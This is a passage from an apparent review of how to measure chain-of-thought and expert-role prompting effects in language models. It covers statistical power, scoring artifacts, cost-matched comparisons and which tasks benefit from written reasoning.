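For 420 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 420) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 65.6% to 74.4%. If an experimenter treats the scores of two prompts as unrelated, the standard error of their difference is √2 times larger, about 3.2 points. A gain would then have to exceed 6 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

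A paired test is more sensitive. It uses the fact that both prompts faced the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard selection affects both scores. Each question contributes +1 if only the new prompt gets it right, −1 if only the old one does and 0 if the outcome is the same. Let d be the share of questions whose outcome changes and g the gain, both written as fractions. The variance of these values is d − g², and the number of questions needed is

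n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (d − g²) ÷ g²

This is Miller's sample-size formula applied to right-or-wrong scores with one answer per question. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gain.

Suppose a prompt changes the outcome on 10% of the questions, with 6% going from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. The gain is 2 points, and the formula gives

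n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.02²) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,950 questions

Without pairing, and starting from 70% accuracy, the experimenter would need about 8,100. The requirement grows quickly as gains get smaller:

| Outcomes that change | Questions for a 5-point gain | For a 2-point gain | For a 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 970 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 310 | 1,950 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 620 | 3,900 | 15,700 |

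Common benchmarks have too few questions for the right-hand side of this table. If 10% of outcomes change, the smallest gain that a single run can reliably detect is about 2.4 points on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, about 3.9 points on the 500 questions of MATH-500, and about 4.3 points on a set of 420.

The 10% may also be too low. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models question by question and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p). At 70% accuracy that is 0.21, which would raise the number of questions needed to detect a 2-point gain to about 4,100. One model's answers under two prompts should agree more often than the answers of two different models, though this may not hold when a prompt changes the whole form of the reply.

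A small experiment that finds no significant gain does not show that the gain is zero. A confidence interval from −2 to +4 points, for example, is compatible with both a useful improvement and slight harm. Expert roles are likely to change accuracy by a few points at most, so many null results for them will be inconclusive in this way.

All these calculations assume that questions are independent, but benchmarks often ask several questions about the same passage or, in technical sets, the same circuit or data table. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 analysis by Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. On that estimate, a true standard error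 of 2.2 points would be reported as roughly 0.9 to 1.3.

### Repeated answers and different templates

A model that picks its tokens at random can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that two runs of one model can differ in score by more than the reported gap between two models.

Sampling several answers to each question and averaging the scores reduces this part of the noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference that a paired test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Each additional answer helps less, because more answers don't reduce the noise from the limited choice of questions. An analysis that treats ten answers to each of the 198 questions as answers to 1,980 independent questions will report far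 too small an error.

Wang measured how much pairing and averaging help. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Experimenters can also remove the randomness with greedy decoding, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise. Greedy decoding can change the model's average score. It also hides the model's uncertainty, because a question that the model would get right 60% of the time is now always answered correctly. When Ariel and colleagues reran five models on MATH-500 with random sampling instead, the average gains changed by less than a point.

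Wording also affects the measured score. *State of What Art?* (2024) reports that simple rephrasings of an instruction can drastically change a model's score and its rank among other models. Rewording can lower accuracy in one subject and raise it in another. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), changing the grammatical voice of questions lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma3-12B in abstract algebra by almost 12%, while replacing words with synonyms raised it in econometrics by 5.6%. Each subject has few questions, so some of these differences may be noise.

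An experimenter can limit the problem by using many templates, each with and without the prompt under test. Any effect a template has on both scores then cancels out of the gain. This may be why the gains in Ariel and colleagues' study were so stable. Lasting differences between the models accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in gains, and templates accounted for the rest. Experiments on expert roles also need several wordings of the role, because a result for "You are an expert in physics" may not hold for "You are a Nobel Prize-winning physicist".

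### Testing many prompts at once

A researcher who tries enough prompts will find one that seems to work. If seven useless prompts each have a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. With 20 prompts it is about 64%. Tests of expert roles are prone to this error because researchers can always try another profession.

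The Holm correction sets a stricter threshold for significance when several prompts are tested. The researcher sorts the results from the smallest p-value to the largest. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the prompt had no effect. With seven prompts, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 7, the next below 0.05 ÷ 6 and so on, and the procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

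*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) shows how much correcting for multiple comparisons can change the results. In 15 of its 36 comparisons between prompting methods and a baseline, the uncorrected 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Ten remained significant after a correction within each combination of model and benchmark, and two after a correction across all 36. An apparent improvement of 5.7 points between two nearly identical conditions, chain of thought with greedy decoding and chain of thought with random sampling, was no longer significant after correction.

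*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) applied several of these controls together. It tested eight prompts on ten multiple-choice datasets and compared them only on the same questions and models, with the same rules for reading the answers. In eight models run without a reasoning mode, five prompts that asked for some form of reasoning beat a direct answer by 3.9 to 4.7 points. The differences among the five were not significant. One of them, which told the model to think as a reliability engineer, gained 4.25 points, no better than the 4.41 points gained by the ordinary step-by-step prompt.

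### Reading the answer correctly

To score a reply, a program first has to find the final answer in it. Many evaluations use fixed text patterns for this, such as "Final answer:" followed by a number. If the model writes its answer in another form, the program may mark a correct answer as wrong.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared such patterns with more careful labels for 36 models on 15 tasks. Pattern matching understated the accuracy of Llama-3 70B on open-ended mathematics by 30 points, almost entirely because the program could not find the answer in the reply. On MATH, it graded only 73% of replies correctly, averaged over models. Such errors can also change rankings. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen-3-32B on MMLU under pattern matching but lost to it when people judged the answers.

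Scoring failures that affect both prompts equally partly cancel out when the gain is calculated. A prompt that changes the format of the reply, as step-by-step and expert-role prompts often do, can distort the gain. Ariel and colleagues scored their data twice, once accepting only correct answers in the required box and once accepting correct answers in any recognisable form. The larger Qwen3.5-122B model usually gave its direct answers to GSM8K without the box. Its gain from chain of thought was 85.4 points under strict scoring and 56.8 under lenient scoring.

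Answer format explained even more of another result. In the requested baseline, adding five example questions with answers but no reasoning seemed to raise accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard by 21.7 points. When scoring was lenient about format, the gain was only 1.4 points. The examples had mainly taught the models to put their answers in the box, which raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 56% to 99%.

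Rigid answer matching also causes some of the reported sensitivity to wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, and reports that differences between templates shrank substantially when model judges replaced rigid matching. Model judges have faults too, such as favouring long answers, which is a particular problem for prompts that lengthen the reply. For numerical questions, a program that recognises several forms of the same number largely avoids both problems.

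### Gains at equal cost

Step-by-step prompts, and most of the elaborate methods that build on them, make a model write longer replies, which take more time and money. The same budget could instead pay for repeated sampling, in which the model answers each question several times and the most common answer is used as the final answer.

Mirzaei compared seven methods with repeated sampling that generated the same number of tokens. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. On GSM8K, a debate between three copies of the 3-billion-parameter model scored 86.7%, 3.4 points higher than a single chain of thought, but used nine times as many tokens. Repeated sampling with as many tokens as the debate scored 89.0%.

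None of the methods was reliably better than repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons. In all ten comparisons where a method was reliably worse, the method had the model review its own work, either by rewriting an answer or by choosing among several. However, the models were small, and with 150 questions the tests could typically detect only differences of at least 5 or 6 points.

A hard limit on reply length changes what it means to compare prompts at equal token use. In one test in *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model scored 56.0% with its thinking mode on and a limit of 512 tokens, but 87.0% with the mode off and a limit of 256. Reserving half of the 512 tokens for the answer did not help, so the problem was the shortened reasoning rather than a missing answer. A limit of 256 tokens leaves plenty of room for ordinary written steps, so the model was not forced to answer directly when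 the mode was off.

Ariel and colleagues found that output limits had a similar effect. Eight models in their built-in reasoning modes averaged 85.5% on MATH-500 with a limit of 30,720 tokens. When they cut the same replies at 3,072 tokens, the average fell to 51.7%. If an experimenter sets one limit for all conditions, the scores may therefore reflect how well each kind of reply fits within that limit.

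An expert role adds only a sentence to the prompt, but it may make the reply longer. If an answer takes 400 tokens with the role and 150 without it, a fairer test would also include a plain prompt that asks for about 400 tokens.

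## Which tasks gain from step-by-step prompting

In early experiments, step-by-step prompts produced large gains on some tests and none on others. The broadest attempt to explain the difference is *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They collected published results and then ran their own experiments, mostly on models from 2024 and none on reasoning models.

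Their explanation centres on symbolic tasks, which map naturally onto an agreed formal system such as arithmetic, algebra or logic. An example is "12 × 4". CommonsenseQA has a question about where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day, which isn't symbolic because there is no agreed way to formalise it, although someone could translate it into logic or simulate the physics. Some tasks, such as solving a murder mystery, fall in between. The rule that the murderer has a motive, the means and an opportunity is formal, but deciding whether a passage gives someone a motive takes common sense.

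### Published results up to 2024

Sprague and colleagues searched all 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024. They kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and found 110 that compared it with direct answers on the same model and dataset. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons. When a paper tried several prompts of one kind, Sprague and colleagues used the best one. They left out methods that call a model several times or connect it to external tools.

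| Type of task | Average gain from chain of thought, in points |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 |
| Mathematics, including physics problems | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |

On these three types together, average accuracy was 45.5% with direct answers and 56.9% with chain of thought. On all other types, the averages were 56.1% and 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues do not count that 0.7-point difference as a success, because chain of thought uses extra computation that could have been used for something else.

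Many of the large gains outside the three types also involved symbolic work. The largest was on BIG-Bench Hard, where even a navigation task depends on counting steps. A few gains had no such explanation, including one on a set of school science questions that was hard to interpret without a breakdown by subject.

Unrequested steps in the papers' baselines may have made these gains too small.

### Twenty datasets and fourteen models

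In their own experiments, Sprague and colleagues told the models to answer immediately and checked that they did. In the direct condition, the answer began on average within about the first 70 characters of the reply, for every model and dataset. They then averaged accuracy over the 14 models in each category:

| Category | Examples | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
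| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard, formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU, school science exams | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | Law school admission test, murder mysteries | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

GSM8K had the largest gains, with average accuracy rising from 32.1% to 84.4% and Qwen 2 7B gaining 67.2 points. On MATH, average accuracy rose from 21.7% to 49.3%, and GPT-4o mini gained the most, 45.3 points. Average accuracy fell by 1.3 points on CommonsenseQA and by 0.4 points on the reading questions of the law school admission test.

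Sprague and colleagues tried four common wordings of the step-by-step prompt on one model and seven datasets and got similar results. Adding worked examples changed the size of some gains but almost never changed which datasets benefited.

They also tested whether the gains outside mathematics and symbolic tasks could be due to chance. With 13 datasets and 14 models there were 182 comparisons, so they divided the usual 5% threshold by 182 and required a p-value below 0.00027. The gain was significant in 59 comparisons, or about a third. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The rest were spread over other datasets, but two of these stood out, both with questions that their creators designed to need several steps:

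- StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, which a model can break down into simpler facts. Ten models gained significantly. Mistral 7B gained 10.3 points, while GPT-4o lost 1.0.
- MuSR consists of long stories with a puzzle to solve, and six models gained significantly. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 87.6% on the murder mysteries and from 45.3% to 67.6% on questions about where characters would look for an object. On a third type, assigning people to teams, 10 of the 14 models did worse with chain of thought.

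With such a strict threshold, the 123 other comparisons may still include real gains of a few points.

### The equals-sign analysis

MMLU and MMLU-Pro cover many subjects, so an average gain does not show which questions benefited. Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether the question or the model's chain-of-thought reply contained an equals sign. A classifier they had trained to predict from the text when chain of thought would help did no better than checking for an equals sign.

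Chain of thought raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MMLU by 1.9 points. Questions containing an equals sign accounted for 1.8 of those points, although they made up only 10.6% of the benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 17 points on these questions and by about 0.1 on the rest.

This is apparently the basis for the paper's statement that equals-sign questions account for "as much as 95%" of the gain on MMLU. The figure is close to the top of a wide range:

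| Model and benchmark | Total gain | From questions with "=" | From other questions | Share from "=" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 94% |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 10% |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 17.7 | 17.1 | 0.6 | 97% |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU-Pro | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 80% |

Across the 14 models, questions with an equals sign account for a median of about 62% of the gain from step-by-step prompting on MMLU and 89% on MMLU-Pro, where roughly four in ten questions have one. The pattern is strong on MMLU-Pro but weaker on MMLU, where several models gained 1 to 3 points from questions without an equals sign.

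An equals sign is also only a rough indicator of calculation, so some cases end up in the wrong group. Code or a variable definition can contain one without any arithmetic. A model may calculate in words or write "≈", and many logic questions need no equation.

The split also depends partly on the model's own reply, so the same question can fall into different groups for different models. If a model needs an equation but fails to write one, its wrong answer counts against chain of thought in the group without equals signs. This makes chain of thought look more useful for calculation, and less useful elsewhere, than it would if the split were based on the questions alone.

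### Planning and execution

Solving a symbolic problem takes two stages. Planning turns the question into a formal description, such as an equation or a program, and execution works out the result. Sprague and colleagues separated the two stages to test which one benefits from written steps.

One of their GSM8K questions concerns a count of 48 people that was overstated by 20%. A plan for it could be the one-line program "people = 48 / 1.20", and executing the plan gives 40. They compared five settings, all with worked examples in the prompt:

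1. Direct answer: the model gives 40 immediately.
2. Chain of thought: the model reasons in ordinary language and then answers.
3. Plan, then direct answer: the model writes the program and immediately states its result.
4. Plan, then chain of thought: the model writes the program and works through it step by step.
5. Plan, then external solver: the model writes the program and a Python interpreter runs it. This method is known as program-aided solving.

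For logic problems, the plan was a set of logical formulas, and the solver was Z3, a program that proves or refutes such formulas. The tests included GSM8K-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K with larger ones, and two logic benchmarks, ContextHub and FOLIO. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, with the easier deductive problems from ContextHub:

| Setting | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub | FOLIO |
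|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1% | 12.8% | 50.0% | 69.5% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2% | 15.8% | 53.5% | 72.9% |
| Chain of thought | 96.1% | 47.8% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| Plan, then chain of thought | 94.7% | 49.7% | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| Plan, then external solver | 94.4% | 68.0% | 91.7% | 70.0% |

On GSM8K, writing a plan raised accuracy only 3.1 points above answering directly, while working through the same kind of plan step by step added another 52.5 points. The plans must have been mostly right, because running them in Python gave 94.4% accuracy. The model could set up most of the problems but could not calculate the results without writing out the steps. This is the main evidence that chain of thought helps with execution, and it fits the theory that written steps let a model do more calculations in sequence.

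An external solver has an advantage because it performs every operation exactly, even with large numbers or long programs. A model has to predict each digit and can get some wrong. This matters little on GSM8K, where the numbers are small, and three of the four models with detailed results did slightly better with chain of thought than with Python. On GSM8K-Hard, all four did better with the solver, by 18 to 26 points.

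Accuracy with Python also fell on GSM8K-Hard, from 94.4% to 68.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. Since Python does not make arithmetic errors of this kind, the extra failures must come from the programs or the questions. Very large numbers can make a word problem about everyday objects such as apples hard to interpret.

A solver also needs a plan in a format it can read. On FOLIO, Z3 could not use 17% to 47% of the models' formulas. Sprague and colleagues substituted random guesses for the missing answers, and chain of thought beat the solver for all four models. Their description of chain of thought as "a poor (but universal) approximation to such solvers" fits both findings, since it is less exact on hard arithmetic but works even when the model cannot write valid formal code.

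Planning did matter in some cases. On the ContextHub problems above, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.0% with direct answers, 55.8% after writing a plan and 73.0% with chain of thought, so a plan alone produced about two thirds of the gain. Some of this gain may reflect a bias in the direct answers, which scored below the 33% or so expected from guessing among the three options.

If the assistant can run code, a user with a numerical question like the pump example can ask for a program instead of written arithmetic. The model then has to write "12 * 9.81 * 25 / 0.70", and the interpreter calculates the result. Running the program will not reveal a wrong formula or a missing unit conversion.

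### Science questions and code

Step-by-step prompting improves accuracy in science subjects when the questions need calculation. On the chemistry questions of MMLU-Pro, chain of thought raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 40.5% to 64.0%, a gain similar to that in mathematics. In physics, it raised the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 41.4%. Business was also among the subjects that gained most, because many of its questions involve sums of money.

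The results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are less useful. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% with either prompt, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25.4% with chain of thought, below the much weaker Llama 2 7B at 28.3%. This suggests a fault in the evaluation, so the scores are poor evidence that written steps do not help with hard science. Sprague and colleagues classed GPQA as mathematical, so these scores also lowered the average gain in that category.

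If chain of thought mainly helps with execution, step-by-step prompts should bring only modest gains on programming, even though it is formal and often difficult. When a model writes code, it only has to plan the program, because a computer executes it. The code itself is also already a written sequence of steps.

*HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (2024) tested models on problems where they must write one function and then use it to solve a harder problem. On HumanEval Pro, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score from 75.0% to 78.0%. The paper calls this improvement significant, but on 164 problems it is only about five more correct programs, well within the noise of a single run. Chain of thought brought no significant improvement on MBPP Pro.

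*Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, covering six models with 7 to 480 billion parameters. Structured methods, which guide the model through a plan before it writes code, raised the share of programs that worked on the first attempt by 5% to 12% on average. The plain step-by-step prompt sometimes lowered that share. The quality of the reasoning also mattered, since plans from strong models gave much better results than plans from weaker ones in the same template. When a stronger model supplies the plan, some of the benefit may come from that model's help, which a user would not get by adding a sentence to a prompt.

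### Multi-step legal reasoning

Legal analysis also has many steps, but few of them are calculations. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 1,389 Chinese decisions about insider trading. Given the facts of a case, a model had to analyse the conduct and determine the person's legal liability.

The standard prompt already told the model that it was "a seasoned legal expert" and asked for a complete chain of reasoning. A second prompt told the model to follow a sequence written by legal experts: how the inside information arose, when the person learned of it, how they traded, what they gained, which law applies and what penalty follows. The experiment therefore tested whether prescribing the steps improved the reasoning, not whether chain of thought improved on direct answers.

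Yu and colleagues scored the replies in two ways. Recall was the share of items in an expert analysis, such as dates, amounts and legal provisions, that appeared correctly in the reply. A model judge also graded the quality of the reasoning out of 100.

| Model | Recall, standard prompt | Recall, prescribed steps | Judge's score, standard prompt | Judge's score, prescribed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
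| GPT-4o | 66.1% | 71.8% | 68.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.5% | 58.9% | 58.1 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.7% | 62.3% | 80.0 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 65.8% | 58.6% | 94.8 | 62.7 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 65.7% | 55.5% | 93.7 | 59.9 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 63.6% | 67.4% | 82.9 | 84.5 |

Under the experts' sequence of steps, recall rose in all four models trained on legal texts and in six of the eight general models. Among the seven reasoning models, recall fell in four and the judge's score fell in five. In a case about a 2007 trade, DeepSeek-R1 cited the correct 2005 version of the securities law under the standard prompt but a 2019 version when following the prescribed steps. Yu and colleagues suggest that an imposed sequence interferes with the way these models already reason. A third prompt, which asked each model to design its own steps first, gave better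 results than the experts' sequence.

The judge graded the three replies side by side, with labels showing which prompt had produced each one, and these labels may have influenced its scores. Its grades agreed with those of legal experts in 88% of a sample of 380 replies. Neither measure gives the share of cases in which the model reached the right verdict, so these results cannot be compared directly with the gains on GSM8K or MMLU. They do show that a prescribed procedure can help one model and harm another on the same task.

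### Factual recall

Three studies from early 2026 show that written steps help models trained to reason even on questions that need a single fact. This contradicts the prediction that they would help little, which follows both from the theory of serial computation and from the idea that written steps mainly help with execution.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, had reasoning models answer questions from memory. The questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. For the baseline, Ma and Hewitt forced three of the models to leave the thinking part of the reply empty, which they could not do with GPT-5.2.

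| Model and dataset | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning plus "think step-by-step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, TriviaQA | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Natural Questions | 24.6% | 30.7% | 32.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, TriviaQA | 41.4% | 55.1% | 56.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, Natural Questions | 23.1% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, TriviaQA | 11.8% | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Natural Questions | 6.8% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
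| GPT-5.2, TriviaQA | not tested | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.2, Natural Questions | not tested | 57.0% | 58.1% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 points, with clear gains in two of the three models. The step-by-step prompt itself added only about 0.8 points over the models' default behavior. Turning on a model's reasoning mode may therefore improve recall, but adding a step-by-step prompt to a model that is already reasoning changes little.

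Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked whether models give wrong answers because they never stored a fact or because they cannot retrieve it. Using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the original passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four different questions about it correctly more than half the time, including two that reversed the fact. For example, one question might ask where the band Oasis played its first concert, and a reversed question might ask which band played its first concert at that venue.

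By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. Across the 13 models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. It helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions. Some models used ordinary chain-of-thought prompts and others used a built-in reasoning mode, so the effect may not depend entirely on special training.

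The format of the questions may explain why Sprague and colleagues saw so little of this. Most of their knowledge and commonsense tests were multiple-choice, so the correct answer was already in the prompt. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled to answer reversed questions but could pick the correct answer from a list as easily for reversed questions as for direct ones. A multiple-choice test can therefore hide an improvement in retrieval. The difference in models probably matters too, since the models of 2024 had not been trained to reason at length.

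Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how reasoning can help when a question has no steps to work through. They used Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates. Writing the phrase only once helped less. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

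The other cause was the content of the reasoning. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. These facts helped considerably more than meaningless text of similar length. They seem to act as cues, much as recalling one name can help a person recall another.

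These cues can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which accounts for part of the gap. The gap shrank but remained when they compared replies to the same question.

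Training can also improve retrieval without written reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) rewarded models during training for correct factual answers given without reasoning. Their accuracy on questions about facts that did not appear in the training data rose by about 27% on average, relative to the starting level.

Reasoning can therefore help even when a technical question depends on a remembered value, such as the density of a fluid. It can make the model more likely to retrieve the right number, especially if the fluid is obscure.

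## Why the instruction adds little to models trained to reason

In Ma and Hewitt's tests of factual recall, reasoning raised accuracy far more than the instruction to reason did. Discussions of step-by-step prompts often merge these two effects, and add a third, the effect of reasoning for longer. Each needs its own comparison:

| Benefit | What the experimenter compares |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | The same model with reasoning and without it |
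| Asking for reasoning | The same model, free to reason, with the step-by-step prompt and without it |
| More reasoning | The same model with a large and a small amount of reasoning |

According to the formula Ariel and colleagues used to correct their baselines, telling a model to reason step by step can add little or nothing even when reasoning itself helps a lot. If reasoning raises accuracy by 40 points, the instruction adds all 40 for a model that never writes steps unprompted, but only 0.05 × 40 = 2 points for one that already writes them in 95% of its replies.

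### How reasoning moved from the prompt into the model

Models write out steps unprompted partly because developers trained them on worked solutions. If the training data contains many problems followed by full derivations, a derivation becomes the most probable continuation of a problem, so the problem alone has the effect that adding "Let's think step by step" had in 2022.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers strengthened the habit. In outline, it repeats four steps over a large set of problems:

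1. The model writes several attempts at a problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in successful attempts become more probable and those in failed attempts less so.
4. The adjusted model moves on to new problems.

The program doesn't check the working, but training would still favour writing it down. If the pump question from the start were in the training set, the model would reach 4.2 kilowatts more often when it wrote down the lifting power before dividing by 0.70 than when it went straight to a number. Training would also favour checking a result wherever checks catch errors. Developers can also teach these habits to a smaller model by training it on chains of thought from a stronger one, as DeepSeek did with its R1-Distill models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues,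 2026) describes all this as turning reasoning from a matter of prompting into one of training.

### What is left of the gain on GSM8K

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the old prompts still add for models that have seen many worked solutions. It tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K. Mathstral-7B specializes in mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B is a general model with strong results on reasoning benchmarks, and Llama-3.1-8B is a general model without an emphasis on reasoning.

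Each model first answered with only the question as its prompt, then with "Let's think step by step" placed at the start of its reply. In other runs, the prompt included one to 16 worked examples, which were either human-written solutions from GSM8K or correct solutions the same model had written earlier.

| Model | Question alone | With the step-by-step phrase | Gain | Best result with human-written examples | Best result with the model's own examples |
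|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 | 80.3% | 84.4% |

The phrase still helped Llama a great deal, and one of the problems shows why. Someone spills a litre of one fruit drink, mixes the rest with another, and wants to know how much water the mixture contains. Mathstral worked through the quantities and correctly answered 15 litres. Llama began with "16 liters", calculated 15, and then returned to 16. Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to show the contrast, and say that Llama sometimes writes good derivations without the phrase.

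The phrase added 2.3 points for each of the other two models. That is about the smallest gain that a single run on GSM8K can reliably detect, though the matching results are some reassurance that the effect is real. The gain is far below the 30 points that Kojima and colleagues measured on the same benchmark in 2022.

Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's accuracy by at least 9.6 points. Its developer, Mistral, had reported 77.1% using examples of this kind, almost seven points below what Pushkin and colleagues got with the question alone. Human-written examples lowered Qwen's accuracy less than the paper's text suggests. The table of results includes a score of 87.6% with these examples, only a point below Qwen's score without them, although the text gives 83.4% as its best score with them.

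Pushkin and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Worked examples guide a model towards writing steps, but they also make it imitate an unfamiliar style, follow a format and process text unrelated to the problem. Llama gained overall because it needed the guidance, while Mathstral already wrote good derivations, so the examples mostly distracted it.

The runs with the models' own examples support this account. These examples removed the mismatch in style, and Mathstral recovered most of its loss, though it still did no better than with the step-by-step phrase alone. Adding an instruction about how to present the answer also lowered accuracy, reducing Qwen's score with one human-written example from 86.9% to 83.4%. The experiment does not fully isolate style, because GSM8K's human-written solutions are terse and a model that imitates them may also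 write fewer steps.

One scoring method failed in the same runs. It searched each reply for a number after four hash marks, the format used in GSM8K's own solutions. Under this method, Qwen scored 3.0% with one example, because 96.5% of its replies had no valid answer in that format. When the researchers had the model restate its final answer as a single number, the same solutions scored 86.9%.

With 16 examples, Qwen's score by the rule rose to 81.1% because the additional examples had taught it where to put the hash marks. Its score by the other method fell slightly, to 84.5%, so the examples had not made its answers more accurate.

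The three models are small, none was trained to produce the long chains of thought typical of a reasoning model, and GSM8K is an easy benchmark by current standards. The results show that training on worked solutions can remove most of the need for the phrase, but they don't establish what the phrase does for a model that reasons at length by default.

### Changing the prompt for a reasoning model

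Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models from early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 model. They mainly studied whether the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy, but they also varied the prompt. In the basic version, they asked for an answer and a confidence level. In others, they told the model to analyse the question step by step, to break it into parts with a confidence level for each, or to give its five best guesses before choosing.

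Average accuracy across the models hardly depended on the prompt. The step-by-step and multi-part versions were not significantly better than the basic one. The clearest exception was Claude, whose accuracy dropped when it had to list five guesses.

Saturation cannot fully explain why the instruction adds little. The models scored above 90% on two of the five benchmarks, which left little to gain, but they scored below 40% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where a better prompt had plenty of room to help. The comparison is weaker evidence about long calculations, because four of the benchmarks were multiple-choice and the fifth asked for short facts.

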